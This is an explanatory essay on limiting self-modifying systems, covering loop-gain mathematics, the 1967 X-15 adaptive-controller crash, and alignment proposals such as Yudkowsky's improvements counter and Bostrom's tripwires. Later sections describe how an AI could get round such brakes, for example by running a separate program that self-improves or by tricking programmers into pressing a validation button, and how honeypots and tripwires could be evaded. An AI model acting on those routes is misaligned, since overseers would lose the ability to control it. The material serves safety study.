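# Gain limits and conservative fallbacks in self-modifying AI systems

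## Feedback, damping and fallback: the ideas needed

A self-modifying system is a system whose operation changes its own parameters, its own code or the system that will replace it. Engineers have built such systems since at least the 1960s, and AI companies now run large ones. They all contain a feedback loop in which the system makes a change and the changed system makes the next one. A mistake in one cycle can therefore carry over into later cycles. Designers restrain the loop in two main ways. A gain limit caps the size, frequency or compounding of the changes. A conservative fallback is a cautious response, such as keeping the old version, that a test triggers when a measurement crosses a preset value.

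### From a controller to a company

A heating controller modifies itself if it weakens its own response after detecting that the room is swinging between too hot and too cold. An ordinary thermostat does not modify itself, because its rule for turning the heating on and off stays the same. The controller only tunes a few numbers. The designer has chosen in advance which ones it can tune, and can usually put bounds on them.

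A software agent, a program in which a language model plans and carries out tasks with tools, may also be able to edit its prompt (the standing instructions that the model reads) and the code that runs it. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) gives the example of a pipeline that makes one code edit after another, guided by a benchmark score. Researchers use the word "self-improvement" loosely. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) finds it applied to models that revise a draft answer, agents that rewrite their own code and systems that carry out AI research. Revising a draft doesn't change the model, so it is not self-modification in the sense above.

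At the largest scale, the system is a company whose models help build the next model. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase. The Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* reports that in September 2026 Anthropic said Claude leads 26% of its model research and development. Anthropic defines leading a task as completing most of it from a high-level prompt while people supervise. Staff still choose which problems to pursue and which results to trust, but their involvement does not break the feedback loop. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, counts researchers, laboratories and evaluation procedures as parts of one self-improving system, because an improvement can pass through all of them and return as a better research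 tool.

Worry about this loop predates any system that could run it. The mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic account of it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at all such activities could design even better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good thought such a machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", as quoted in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*

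### Loop gain

Whether anything like an explosion follows depends on how strongly the loop feeds back. Suppose a small disturbance enters the loop, such as a slightly better research tool or a slightly wrong setting. One cycle later its effect returns, multiplied by a factor called the loop gain. With a loop gain of 1.2, the disturbance reaches about 6.2 times its original size after ten cycles (1.2¹⁰). With a gain of 0.8, it shrinks to about 0.11 of its original size. The dividing line between growth and decay is 1, and small differences around it matter in the long run. After a hundred cycles, a gain of 0.98 leaves about 0.13 of the disturbance, while a gain of 1.02 makes it about seven times its original size.

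When a microphone is near its own loudspeaker, sound from the speaker can enter the microphone and come out amplified, again and again. According to the lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Feedback*, the combined gain of the amplifier and the return path must stay below one for the system to be stable. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, applies the same idea to AI research and expects a closed loop of near-identical models to break down into noise. Whether or not that forecast holds, errors can compound just as skill can.

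In a company-sized loop, the gain depends on several links. Better algorithms have to produce a more capable model, and that model has to speed up the search for better algorithms. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, measure each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in an output that follows from a 1% change in an input, and multiply the elasticities along the loop. One weak link, such as a shortage of computing power for experiments, therefore lowers the gain of the whole loop. By their rough calculation, progress would accelerate without any growth in staff or computing power if each one-unit rise in model capability, on an index from the research group Epoch AI, raised research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate that the actual figure since the launch of coding agents is about 9% and has recently been increasing.

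So the loop alone does not guarantee Good's explosion. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the same point and lists energy, hardware, data, human decisions and diminishing returns among the possible limits on growth.

### What damping can and cannot do

Damping means applying only part of a proposed change, or applying the change more slowly. It is the most natural gain limit, and its effect depends on the kind of loop.

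MIT OpenCourseWare's *Stability*, a textbook chapter on feedback systems, describes how some loops become unstable by over-correcting. The system acts to remove an error, but the action takes effect late. If the system corrects strongly, it tends to overshoot and create an error in the opposite direction. If the new error is larger than the old one, the swings grow until the equipment reaches its limits.

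Write e(n) for the error at cycle n, k for the strength of the full correction and a for the fraction of it that the system applies. Then

e(n+1) = (1 − ak) e(n).

The loop gain is the size of 1 − ak, and a negative value of 1 − ak means that the error changes sign each cycle. With k = 2.5 and the full correction (a = 1), the factor is −1.5, so an error of 1 becomes −1.5, then 2.25, and keeps growing. With half the correction (a = 0.5), the factor is −0.25 and the error nearly vanishes in two or three cycles. This loop settles for any fraction between 0 and 0.8, but a very small fraction makes it slow. At a = 0.04, the error needs about 22 cycles to fall to a tenth of its original size.

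The textbook chapter works through an amplifier example with the same trade-off. Because of its internal lags, the amplifier is stable only while its amplification stays below 8. At 8 it oscillates steadily, and at 64 the oscillation grows. An amplification of 1 is safe, but the feedback then suppresses errors less.

Other loops run away by compounding. Here each change pushes in the same direction as the last, and the equation has a plus sign:

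x(n+1) = (1 + ak) x(n).

Take k = 0.2. At a = 1 the quantity x doubles every 3.8 cycles, and at a = 0.5 it doubles every 7.3. No positive value of a, however small, brings the factor down to 1. The same halving thus has very different results in the two loops:

| Cycle | Over-correcting, a = 1 | Over-correcting, a = 0.5 | Compounding, a = 1 | Compounding, a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
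| 1 | −1.5 | −0.25 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 0.06 | 1.44 | 1.21 |
| 4 | 5.06 | 0.004 | 2.07 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 57.7 | under 0.00001 | 6.19 | 2.59 |

Damping cures over-correction because the response was too large and there is a right size for it to return to. It only slows compounding.

Burtsev models a loop in which further progress gets harder as easy discoveries run out. The loop amplifies improvements only if feedback outweighs this growing difficulty, which the model measures with a "recursive reproduction number". In the simplest version, more staff or computing power speeds up the feedback and the growing difficulty equally, so the pace changes but the number stays the same. By the same reasoning, slowing a compounding loop does not stop it from compounding. Limiting the share of each improvement that reaches the next model would lower the number, because it would weaken only the feedback.

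Slowing a compounding loop still helps if people use the extra time to find and stop a growing fault. If that takes them five cycles, the fault in the example above grows to 2.5 times its original size without damping and 1.6 times with it.

### Threshold tests and their errors

A fallback needs a trigger. Any threshold test combines a quantity to measure, a cutoff, a party that does the measuring and an action to take when the cutoff is crossed. Each of these can go wrong separately.

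The measured quantity is nearly always a proxy, a score that stands in for what people want. Setting the threshold includes deciding how long a reading must persist before it counts. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026), which applies control theory to AI agents, proposes that an agent rebuild its structure only when sustained evidence, rather than a single bad reading, shows that ordinary adjustment is not enough. It matters who does the measuring, because a system that can predict the test can tailor its changes to pass it. If no action is fixed in advance, crossing the threshold leads only to a discussion.

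A system may use several tests in sequence. In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026), a signal measured during normal operation triggers a change to the agent. The system keeps the change only if measurement confirms that it helps and behaviour that used to succeed does not get worse.

A gate is the procedure that decides whether a modified version of a system (the candidate) replaces the version in use (the incumbent). It can make two kinds of mistake. False acceptance means adopting a candidate that is no better than the incumbent, and false rejection means turning down a real improvement. Avoiding only one of these mistakes is trivial, since a gate can simply reject every candidate or accept every candidate.

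A designer has to trade false acceptances against false rejections. Suppose a benchmark measures the difference between candidate and incumbent with a random error whose standard deviation is one point, and the gate requires a lead of at least one point. It will accept a candidate that is only equal to the incumbent about 16% of the time, and reject one that is truly two points better about 16% of the time. Raising the required lead to two points cuts false acceptance to 2.3% but raises false rejection to 50%. Reducing both takes more evidence. Four times as many test questions would halve the random error, and both rates would then be 2.3% with a required lead of one point.

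The risk of accepting a worthless candidate grows with the number tested. If each worthless candidate has a 2.3% chance of passing the gate, the chance that at least one of fifty will pass is about 68%, so some designs set an error budget for the whole series of tests. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* combines a required lead with a gain limit, which caps how complex the learner may become.

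*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that, however much testing it does, a fully automated gate that always reaches a decision will wrongly accept or wrongly reject some possible candidate. The proof starts from a poor incumbent and constructs a candidate that runs the gate on itself. The candidate behaves badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it, so either verdict is wrong. Adding randomness to the gate does not help. The theorem does not cover gates that consult a person, but that person may still judge wrongly.

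The theorem concerns the worst case, which ordinary engineering limits can avoid. If the gate considers a finite number of candidates and gives each a fixed time to run, it can check them all and make neither mistake, as measured by the timed score. But the timed score can rise while the true score falls, and Moser and colleagues describe a series of updates in which this happens at every step. The original program solves all ten tasks but none within the time limit, so its timed score is 0 and its true score is 10. Each update makes the program fast enough on one more task but unable to solve another at all. After five updates, both scores are 5. The gate has made no mistakes by the timed score, but the system can solve only half as many tasks as before. An occasional test with a much longer time limit would have exposed the loss.

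### What each fallback needs

The simplest cautious response is to keep the incumbent. The candidate never takes over, so there is nothing to repair. But this is only as safe as the incumbent is under current conditions. A spam filter tuned to last year's messages, for example, may work poorly on this year's.

Undoing a change applies once the candidate is in use. It requires an earlier version saved where the system cannot alter it, and the damage must be reversible. For example, restoring the old code does not recall emails that the new code sent. Delay also makes undoing harder, because later changes may depend on the faulty one and have to be undone too.

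A test can instead trigger a smaller next change, which adds damping only when it is needed. This suits a loop that over-corrects, provided its changes can be scaled down. An engineer can halve an adjustment to a number, but half of a code patch may not run.

Waiting requires the loop to stop or slow down, and someone to use the pause to gather evidence that could change the decision. A controller that keeps a machine steady often cannot stop acting while its designers think. A company's difficulty is that its rivals have their own loops. The Los Angeles Times reports that Anthropic has said it would slow or temporarily pause development if its global competitors verifiably did the same.

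## An aircraft controller that set its own gain: the X-15 crash of 1967

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that made 199 flights between 1959 and 1968. One of the three built, X-15-3, had an automatic control system, the Minneapolis-Honeywell MH-96, that set its own gain in flight. Gain is the amount of correction a controller applies per unit of error. The MH-96 kept its gain between a floor and a ceiling, and used a threshold test to lower it when the controls began to oscillate. On 15 November 1967, X-15-3 came out of a spin with its gain at the ceiling. Its tail surfaces began to swing back and forth, the aircraft broke up, and the pilot, Major Michael Adams, died.

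### Why one gain was not enough

A B-52 bomber released the X-15 at about 45,000 feet. The X-15's rocket then took it as high as 354,200 feet, and it glided back to land about 12 minutes after release. It steered by turning its tail surfaces against the oncoming air, whose dynamic pressure depends on air density and speed. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) reports that this pressure ranged from practically zero to 1,889 pounds per square foot.

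The loop gain is the controller's gain multiplied by the effect of the control surfaces. If one degree of tail movement turns the aircraft ten times as hard in thick air as in thin air, a controller gain that suits thick air gives a tenth of the needed correction in thin air. A gain that suits thin air gives ten times the needed correction in thick air, so the aircraft over-corrects.

On the other two X-15s, the pilot selected the gains. Engineers could also have programmed the gain to vary with measured speed and altitude, but that would have required reliable air data and good knowledge of the aircraft's aerodynamics. The MH-96 needed neither because it found the highest usable gain by continuous experiment during the flight.

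### How the MH-96 found its gain

The system worked in much the same way in pitch (nose up or down) and in roll:

1. A circuit converted the pilot's stick movement into a desired rate of rotation, with a lag of half a second in pitch and a third of a second in roll.
2. A gyroscope measured the actual rate. The difference between the two was the error.
3. The system multiplied the error by the variable gain and sent the result to a servo, a small actuator that directed the large hydraulic actuators on the tail.
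4. A filter extracted one narrow band of frequencies from the servo signal, and a further circuit turned the strength of the oscillation in that band into a voltage.
5. A motor lowered the gain if the voltage was above a fixed reference, and raised it if the voltage was below.

The filter was tuned to the frequency at which the loop of servo and actuator would start to oscillate if the gain was too high. Above a critical gain, the oscillation grows until some part of the machinery reaches a limit, and then continues at a steady size. Engineers call this steady oscillation a limit cycle. The MH-96 used a very small limit cycle to detect that the gain had reached the critical value.

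Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, write the input to the gain changer as

y = |F| − k,

where F is the filtered control signal and k is the threshold. A positive y lowers the gain and a negative y raises it. The system therefore raised the gain whenever F was small. F is small when the gain is too low, but also when an oscillation exists and the filter does not receive it.

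The design also left almost no safety margin. Thompson and Welsh write in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems* that the aim was to run the servo loop with a nearly zero gain margin, so that the aircraft always had the strongest damping available.

### Setting the limits

Engineers chose the MH-96's gain range as a compromise. Before the MH-96 first flew, a weaker damping system had made the horizontal tail vibrate at its natural frequency on another flight. The MH-96 had much higher gains, so it needed a strong filter to block that frequency. The filter delayed the signal, and the delay caused new limit cycles. NASA reports that the team found an acceptable setting only after lowering the whole gain range.

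A second set of channels, with fixed gains, provided the floor. They ran in parallel with the adaptive channels and were strong enough to fly the aircraft in an emergency at any point in its flight.

Tests on a ground simulator with real control hardware exposed a problem with the threshold test. The X-15's mechanical linkages had so much play that small movements did not reach the tail. During a simulated return from high altitude, the gain was at its ceiling, which became too high as the air thickened. The play kept the loop open, so no oscillation appeared and the gain stayed up. Then a larger disturbance took up the play, and the controls shook.

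The shaking was severe because the servos moved faster than the hydraulic actuators could follow. An actuator's rate limit is the highest speed at which it can move a surface, and on the X-15 it was 26 degrees a second. The engineers restricted the fluid flow to the servos to bring the servos' speed closer to this limit. They also changed the gain computer so that it cut the gain before the pilot could notice any shaking.

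NASA describes this reduction only as rapid. For a simulated version, Dydek (2007), in *Guaranteed Margins and Performance for an Adaptive Flight Control System*, set the pitch gain to stay between 0.1 and 1.0, falling by at most 0.5 per second and rising by at most 0.2 per second. The gain therefore needs at least 1.8 seconds to fall from its maximum to its minimum, and at least 4.5 seconds to rise back. It is deliberately allowed to fall faster than it rises because too much gain is more dangerous than too little.

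### Sixty-five flights

The MH-96 first flew on 20 December 1961 and passed its acceptance tests within seven flights. Nine pilots then used it on 58 more. Over all 65 flights, two lasting failures affected its performance, and the pilot noticed only one of them. Maintenance technicians found eight other failed components that had not affected its performance in flight, partly because each adaptive channel could raise its gain to make up for the loss of its twin.

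The clearest benefit came during reentry. Because its gain was already high, the MH-96 damped the aircraft's swings before aerodynamic forces built up. With the fixed-gain system, the swings usually lasted until their frequency was changing too fast for a pilot to damp them by hand. In an appendix to NASA's report, one X-15 pilot called the adaptive aircraft vastly superior in space and during entry.

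Elsewhere the pilots gave the two systems similar ratings. The fixed-gain system's damping varied with flight conditions, but at reasonable dynamic pressures it never fell low enough to bother them. Thompson and Welsh concluded that adaptive control had not substantially improved handling, even for an aircraft with the X-15's performance. The advantage of adaptive control was that it could cope with unexpected conditions. In a simulator, it kept the aircraft flyable after engineers had changed the aerodynamics so much that no pilot could have flown it unaided.

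The gain was usually wrong. Turbulence, electrical noise and vigorous use of the stick all produced signal in the filter's band, which lowered the gain below the critical value. At other times the gain rose above it. Most of these errors had no effect a pilot could feel. On two flights, however, the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll, because the X-15 used the same pair of tail surfaces for pitch and roll, and the pitch commands had taken up all the available movement.

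### Flight 3-65

The last flight carried a new source of electrical noise, an experiment called a traversing probe in the right wingtip pod. The *X-15 Operations Flight Report* (Capasso, 1967) lists the probe among the items that the crew had made operational for the flight. Nobody had required a test of it under flight conditions, because it did not count as critical to flight. The times below come from *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* (Barshi, Statler and Orr).

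| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:30:07 | The B-52 releases X-15-3 at 45,000 feet |
| 10:31:07 | At about 90,000 feet, arcing in the probe's motor drive disturbs the electrical system |
| 10:31:40 | Adams begins a planned wing-rocking manoeuvre, during which a slow drift to the right starts |
| 10:32:28 | Adams reports the loss of the pitch and roll dampers |
| 10:32:51 | A ground controller reports the peak, at about 261,000 feet |
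| 10:33:05 | Adams switches to manual control of the steering rockets |
| 10:33:53 | The electrical disturbance ends |
| 10:34:01 | Adams reports a spin |
| 10:34:30 | After three turns the spin stops, and the aircraft enters a 45-degree inverted dive |
| 10:34:37 | The tail surfaces start a limit cycle at 26 degrees a second |
| 10:34:54 | The aircraft begins to break up |

The gain affected steering well before the dive. At high altitude, where the air was too thin for the tail to work, the X-15 steered with small rockets. A high gain normally meant thin air, so to save fuel the MH-96 switched the rockets on when the average gain rose above 90% of its maximum and off when it fell below 60%. On this flight, electrical noise repeatedly drove the gain down, and the rockets stayed off for most of the time outside the atmosphere. Reducing the gain was meant to be cautious, but it disabled the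 only effective means of steering.

Adams had no indicator for this. Whenever he had to perform a task, the rockets happened to have just come back on, and the aircraft responded. When he finally took manual control, he apparently misread a two-mode attitude display, and he steered further off course. The aircraft was sideways to its flight path when it started to spin.

Another threshold test gave a false result during the spin. A circuit disconnected the yaw gyroscope when the measured yaw rate passed 20 degrees a second, on the assumption that only a broken gyroscope would give such a reading, but a spin gives the same reading. The aircraft lost its yaw damping about ten seconds into the spin, again without any warning to the pilot.

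### Why the gain did not come down

By the end of the spin, all the gains had reached their maximum. Thompson and Welsh attribute this to masking. The electronics could carry signals only up to a certain size, and Adams's large commands and the fast rotation used up that range. For example, if a circuit can pass at most 10 units and receives a slow signal of 15 with an oscillation of plus or minus 1 on top, it puts out a steady 10 and the oscillation disappears. The filter then passes nothing, so the motor raises the gain.

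The aircraft then fell from about 120,000 feet to about 60,000, where the air is more than ten times as dense. The gain had been harmless at the top of the dive but was far too high in the denser air. The servo loop became unstable, and the oscillation grew until the actuators reached their rate limit.

At that point the rate limit made the oscillation persist. The surfaces moved in a sawtooth through a total of 20 degrees at their maximum rate, so each sweep took about 0.8 seconds and a full cycle about 1.5. To follow a smooth oscillation of that size and period, they would have had to reach about 41 degrees a second. An actuator that cannot keep up is still moving one way after the command has reversed. The delay can approach a quarter of a cycle, here almost 0.4 seconds, and late corrections make an over-correcting loop oscillate. Adams could not work around the problem because the surfaces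 oscillating in pitch also controlled roll.

The rate limit is therefore a good explanation of why the oscillation lasted and why the pilot lost control, but the masking is also needed to explain why the gain was at its ceiling when the dive began. Thompson and Welsh leave open whether commands from the pilot or from the system itself kept the gain up during the dive.

### The disagreement over the cause

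Dydek and colleagues treat the crash as a failure of an adaptive controller that had no proof of stability. Their computer model of the X-15 and the MH-96 represented the electrical fault as an 80% loss of effectiveness in the right tail surface, 80 seconds into the flight. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, left its planned path near the peak, spun and developed a limit cycle. Unlike the real aircraft, it did not recover from the spin, and its wing-rocking manoeuvre was not excessive.

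They then replaced the MH-96 with a modern design that measures more of the aircraft's motion, adjusts many parameters, accounts for how far the control surfaces can travel, and caps the size of its own adjustments. With the same 80% loss, the aircraft completed the flight almost as accurately as an undamaged one. They conclude that every X-15 flight would have ended safely with such a controller. A later version of the work, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2010), again builds the controller around limits on the size of surface movements.

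That conclusion goes further than the simulation supports. Dydek and colleagues worked from the radio transcript, without recorded flight data. The records that Thompson and Welsh plotted show a disturbed gain and a servo disconnection of about five seconds, followed much later by both surfaces swinging together at full speed. This is hard to reconcile with one surface permanently losing most of its effect. The model also limits how far the surfaces move but not how fast, and it omits the steering rockets, so it cannot show whether the new controller would have escaped the oscillation that destroyed the aircraft. Dydek also notes that the proven guarantee against any partial loss of a control surface holds for a linear model but fails for the full nonlinear aircraft.

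Later NASA studies examined the whole chain of events. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014) tried to settle the open questions about how the control system, the other equipment and the people involved had interacted. In *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014) used reconstructed flight data and simulation to trace the loss of control to failures in electrical power, flight control and instruments that also misled the pilot.

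Barshi and colleagues identify the untested probe as the trigger. They also fault ground control, which kept telling Adams that he was in good shape after several signs of malfunction, and they think it could very likely have saved the flight by aborting it. They hold the MH-96 partly responsible as well. It had a known tendency to oscillate near maximum gain, and its limit cycle produced the loads that broke the aircraft. Switching it off when Adams took manual control would probably have prevented the oscillation.

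The gain changer followed its rule throughout, so this evidence does not fit the popular account that the adaptive system malfunctioned and crashed the aircraft. Thompson and Welsh had said as early as 1970 that the system worked as designed, but that nobody had designed it for this combination of conditions. They did not excuse the adaptive feature, however, because it was supposed to cope with such real-world complications. Their verdict remains the most convincing. The same test produced two opposite errors within minutes. Noise first made it lower the gain when it should have stayed high, and masking then made it raise the gain when it should have come down.

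### Reaction time

Seventeen seconds passed between the start of the limit cycle and the start of the break-up, enough for about eleven swings of the tail. The gain changer could act much faster. On the ground, after the engineers' changes, it had cut the gain before a pilot could feel the shaking. So the speed of the reduction, once under way, was probably not the weak point. The response time that matters also includes detection, from the onset of the fault to the end of the correction, and a faster correction doesn't help if the signal never gets through.

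The backup was Adams, who could have lowered the gain by hand. But no instrument showed that it was high, and seventeen seconds was too little time for him to diagnose the fault in a violently pitching aircraft.

A lower gain ceiling in thick air would have worked without the system detecting any oscillation. The MH-96 had one ceiling for the whole flight, and a value suited to near-vacuum gave no protection at 60,000 feet. Thompson and Welsh suggested using a few fixed gains or a simple schedule instead of continuous adaptation. But such a schedule depends on data about flight conditions, and the computer that supplied Adams's flight data also malfunctioned on this flight, so the schedule would have needed a sensor that the electrical fault could not affect.

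## Early alignment proposals for a brake on self-improvement

The MH-96 could change only its gains, within a range engineers had fixed in advance, but a program that rewrites its own code might also rewrite its limits. Eliezer Yudkowsky addressed this problem in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), a book-length design proposal from the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that planned to build a self-improving AI. He proposed that such a system count its own improvements and stop when the count ran too far ahead of human review. He had no such system to test, so his thresholds are illustrative and supported only by argument.

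### Capability without guidance

Yudkowsky's precedent was Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat. It consisted mostly of heuristics, which were rules of thumb written as code. Some of these rewrote others, including the ones that did the rewriting. Yudkowsky thought that when Lenat first switched Eurisko on, there was a tiny chance of a "hard takeoff", a rise to superintelligence within weeks or hours. He was disturbed that, as far as he knew, nobody had considered the possibility. Manhattan Project physicists had at least written a paper calculating whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere.

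The deeper problem, according to Yudkowsky, was that a system could become capable of a takeoff long before its goals were ready. He argued that a takeoff becomes possible once a system has enough computing power and enough skill at rewriting its own code. Neither depends on how much work the programmers have done to make its goals "Friendly", his word for benevolent towards people. If the ability came first, he argued, the programmers should ask the system to hold off while they caught up. He called this temporary delay a "controlled ascent", which his glossary defines as a rule that self-improvement should not outpace programmer guidance.

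### The improvements counter

Yudkowsky thought that building the brake into a primitive system was an ordinary programming job. His example is an imaginary program, built roughly like Eurisko, that makes about 1,000 improvements a day. Creating a heuristic or successfully adjusting a parameter counts as an improvement. In the simplest version, the program alerts its programmers, saves its state and shuts down if it makes 50,000 improvements within 24 hours. It checks the count after every improvement, because a fast machine could improve a great deal in an hour.

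He preferred a version that counts improvements nobody has reviewed, over any length of time. The programmers press a button to validate everything up to, say, half an hour ago, which removes those improvements from the count. The response then comes in stages:

| Improvements without validation | Response |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | The system sends the programmers an early alert |
| 50,000 | It stops pursuing self-improvement but keeps running |
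| 51,000 | It saves its state and shuts down |
| 51,050 | In a system of intermediate ability, separate code forces the shutdown |

The gap between 50,000 and 51,000 allows for learning that continues automatically after the system has stopped trying to improve. At the normal pace, the programmers could go 50 days without pressing the button before anything stopped. During a two-week holiday, the system would make 14,000 improvements, enough to trigger an alert. During a busy spell of 10,000 improvements an hour, the programmers would have to validate at least every five hours to keep the system running.

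This design limits how far changes can compound without review. It does not limit the speed of reviewed changes. The early alert is less useful in a real takeoff. If the rate of improvement doubles every hour from its normal level, the count passes 10,000 after about 7.4 hours and 50,000 after about 9.7, so the programmers get 2.3 hours' notice. If the rate doubles every minute, they get 2.3 minutes. The automatic stop matters more than the alert because the programmers, like Adams, may not have time to diagnose the fault.

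The count is also a crude proxy, because it gives a trivial adjustment the same weight as a fundamental redesign. Yudkowsky acknowledged that it would miss a takeoff that consisted of a few very good improvements or finished before the 50,000th improvement. He called the counter a makeshift safeguard that offered 90% of the possible benefit for 10% of the effort, and recommended it for every recursively self-improving system. He expected almost none of the alerts to signal a real takeoff, but thought them worthwhile because a system left running overnight should not change beyond its team's recognition by morning.

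Yudkowsky required only the programmers' approval to continue and gave no outside body a say. After a shutdown, the programmers would add an explanation of why the system should slow down, or change it so that it could keep running without improving itself, and then restart it. Unless society had become much calmer about the prospect, he wanted a project in the middle of a hard takeoff to call the Singularity Institute's adviser on Friendliness, and the adviser to tell nobody else. Hibbard's *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003) called the institute's neglect of the political process a fundamental error. The criticism applies directly to the brake, because the people who decide whether to restart the system have the most invested in its progress.

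### A brake the system must accept

The counter fits poorly with the rest of *Creating Friendly AI*. Yudkowsky ruled out any solution that relies on the AI having limited intelligence or believing something false, because such a solution would eventually fail. He also told designers to assume that nobody can constrain an AI by force. In his comparison, a cautious accountant planning a toll bridge assumes half the expected traffic, while a cautious engineer assumes ten times the expected traffic, most of it heavy trucks. The designer of a self-improving system should likewise plan for one that is more powerful and independent than expected.

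A counter that the system does not know about fails this standard, even if the system is not hostile to it. Yudkowsky pointed out that a program tidying its own code might mistake an unexplained shutdown routine for a bug and delete it. He therefore meant the hard-coded version only for systems too simple to notice it. A more mature system would have to treat the shutdown as justified by its own goals.

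He argues that the system values self-improvement because it expects a more capable version of itself to be more Friendly. That expectation holds only while people are checking the changes, since the system may contain errors it cannot detect. Once the system improves faster than people can guide it, further improvement makes an unFriendly future more likely, so its value turns negative. In his illustration, the value of further growth drops from +1,000 to −100 at the 50,000 mark, and to −10,000 at 51,000. The improvements already made keep their value, so the system waits rather than undoing them.

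Yudkowsky thought that a system wise enough to work out for itself why it should slow down would probably also be wise enough to handle a fast ascent safely, so the brake would add little. His solution was to require only that the system be able to accept the reason when the programmers give it. To do that, the system must treat its current goals as uncertain guesses about what Friendliness is, and the programmers' statements as evidence. The approach depends heavily on those statements, which were not settled. Yudkowsky (2004) replaced his account of what Friendliness is in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*.

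He also argued that a controlled ascent is possible only until the system is intelligent enough to predict everything the programmers might tell it, because their actual approval would then give it no new information. He doubted that any well-designed set of goals could justify a permanent delay, so he proposed a temporary one.

### The incentive to defeat a block

A system that accepts a reason to stop improving itself will still continue if it has a stronger reason to do so. Omohundro (2008) concluded that attempts to stop or limit self-improvement would probably fail, because a system can get around an internal restriction in endless ways unless its designers word it extremely carefully. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Averting the convergent instrumental strategy of self-improvement*, turned this concern into a requirement for designers.

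More ability helps with almost any goal, so a system that plans towards a goal has a reason to improve itself. A block on self-improvement hinders the plan, so getting round the block becomes useful too. Suppose a system's goal is to prove theorems and a rule forbids it to edit its own code. It could write and run a separate program that proves theorems better. This would obey the rule but defeat the rule's purpose, and the system could find this workaround with the same kind of search it uses to find proofs.

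Yudkowsky concluded that limiting an AI's abilities also requires removing its incentive to self-improve. Otherwise, the only safeguard is one that the system has reason to defeat. He did not explain how to remove the incentive.

The controlled ascent proposal of 2001 makes further improvement undesirable by the system's own standards. But if pressing the validation button restores the value of growth, the system could gain by getting the button pressed even when nobody has looked at the changes. Yudkowsky had proposed closing a similar gap by training the system to treat typed words as evidence of what a programmer thinks, for instance by letting it watch programmers correct their own typing errors. A button press obtained by trickery would then not count as evidence of approval. It is still unclear whether training can reliably produce that distinction, and his proposal includes no experiment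 to settle it.

The argument applies only to systems that plan and can represent their own limits. The MH-96 could not look for a way past its limits. The more a system knows about its own construction, the less its designers can rely on such a block.

### Tripwires

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a brake outside the system called a tripwire, a test that shuts the system down if it detects signs of danger. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, lists three things a tripwire can monitor: behaviour, ability and the content of the system's internal processes. The developers run the tests without the system's knowledge, so the tests do not depend on its cooperation.

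The ability test is the most similar to Yudkowsky's counter. Developers would frequently measure the system's skills, and slow or pause it if it improved unexpectedly fast or came near a dangerous level. Because the test measures results, it could detect a single brilliant improvement that a counter would miss. A behavioural test might use a honeypot, such as a fake internet connection wired to an off switch. A content test might trigger a shutdown when the system changes its internal representation of its goals. Developers can run a content test only if they can read that representation, which they cannot do in many neural networks.

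Bostrom recommended tripwires during development but doubted they could contain a full superintelligence, which might find a way around any test people devise. A honeypot works only while the system believes the connection is real, and Yudkowsky had warned against relying on false beliefs. Bostrom also stressed that even a tripwire that works perfectly adds no safety if impatient managers switch the system back on, or change it just enough to keep the alarm quiet. The term has since moved into policy, where the Carnegie Endowment (2024) uses "tripwire" for a level of AI ability that triggers commitments made in advance.

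*Superintelligence 13* adds that tripwires only stall a system, so a less careful project may overtake the one that stopped. It also says this may be too pessimistic, because a restrained AI could still do useful work and help stabilize the situation. A reader commenting on the guide proposed a step limit, under which the system would halt for instructions once it was 99.95% sure it had advanced its objective by 1%. If each approval allowed another 1%, doubling would take about 70 approvals. The reader conceded that a system expecting the next request could start preparing for it early.

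### Salib's case for self-restraint

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib argues that a capable AI system would have its own reasons to hold back from self-improvement, apart from any restraint people impose. He takes the standard argument that advanced AI endangers people and applies it to an AI considering its own successor. He uses "want" and "fear" as shorthand for how a goal-directed system would act. Salib credits the economist Joshua Gans with an earlier formal model, but thinks it depends on doubtful assumptions, including that the AI can never solve the problem of giving its own goals to a successor.

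Salib borrows two premises from the standard argument: that high ability is compatible with any goal, and that nearly any goal gives a capable system reason to gather resources and protect itself. A successor with different goals would therefore be a dangerous rival to the AI that built it. He then has to show that an AI would struggle to pass on its goals and would recognise the danger before it could improve itself.

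Salib argues that an AI could fail to pass on its goals even if it trained its successor with the scoring rule its designers had used, because training may teach a system to pursue something that merely went along with a high score. An AI trained to make paper clips might come to value bending metal. If it trained a successor with the same rule, the successor might find that casting clips scores better and come to value casting, which would make it a failure by the original system's standards. Salib cites an experiment in which an AI was rewarded for opening chests with keys. Chests always outnumbered keys in training, so collecting every key helped it earn more reward. In a new environment with twice as many keys as chests, the AI still collected all the keys before opening the last chest.

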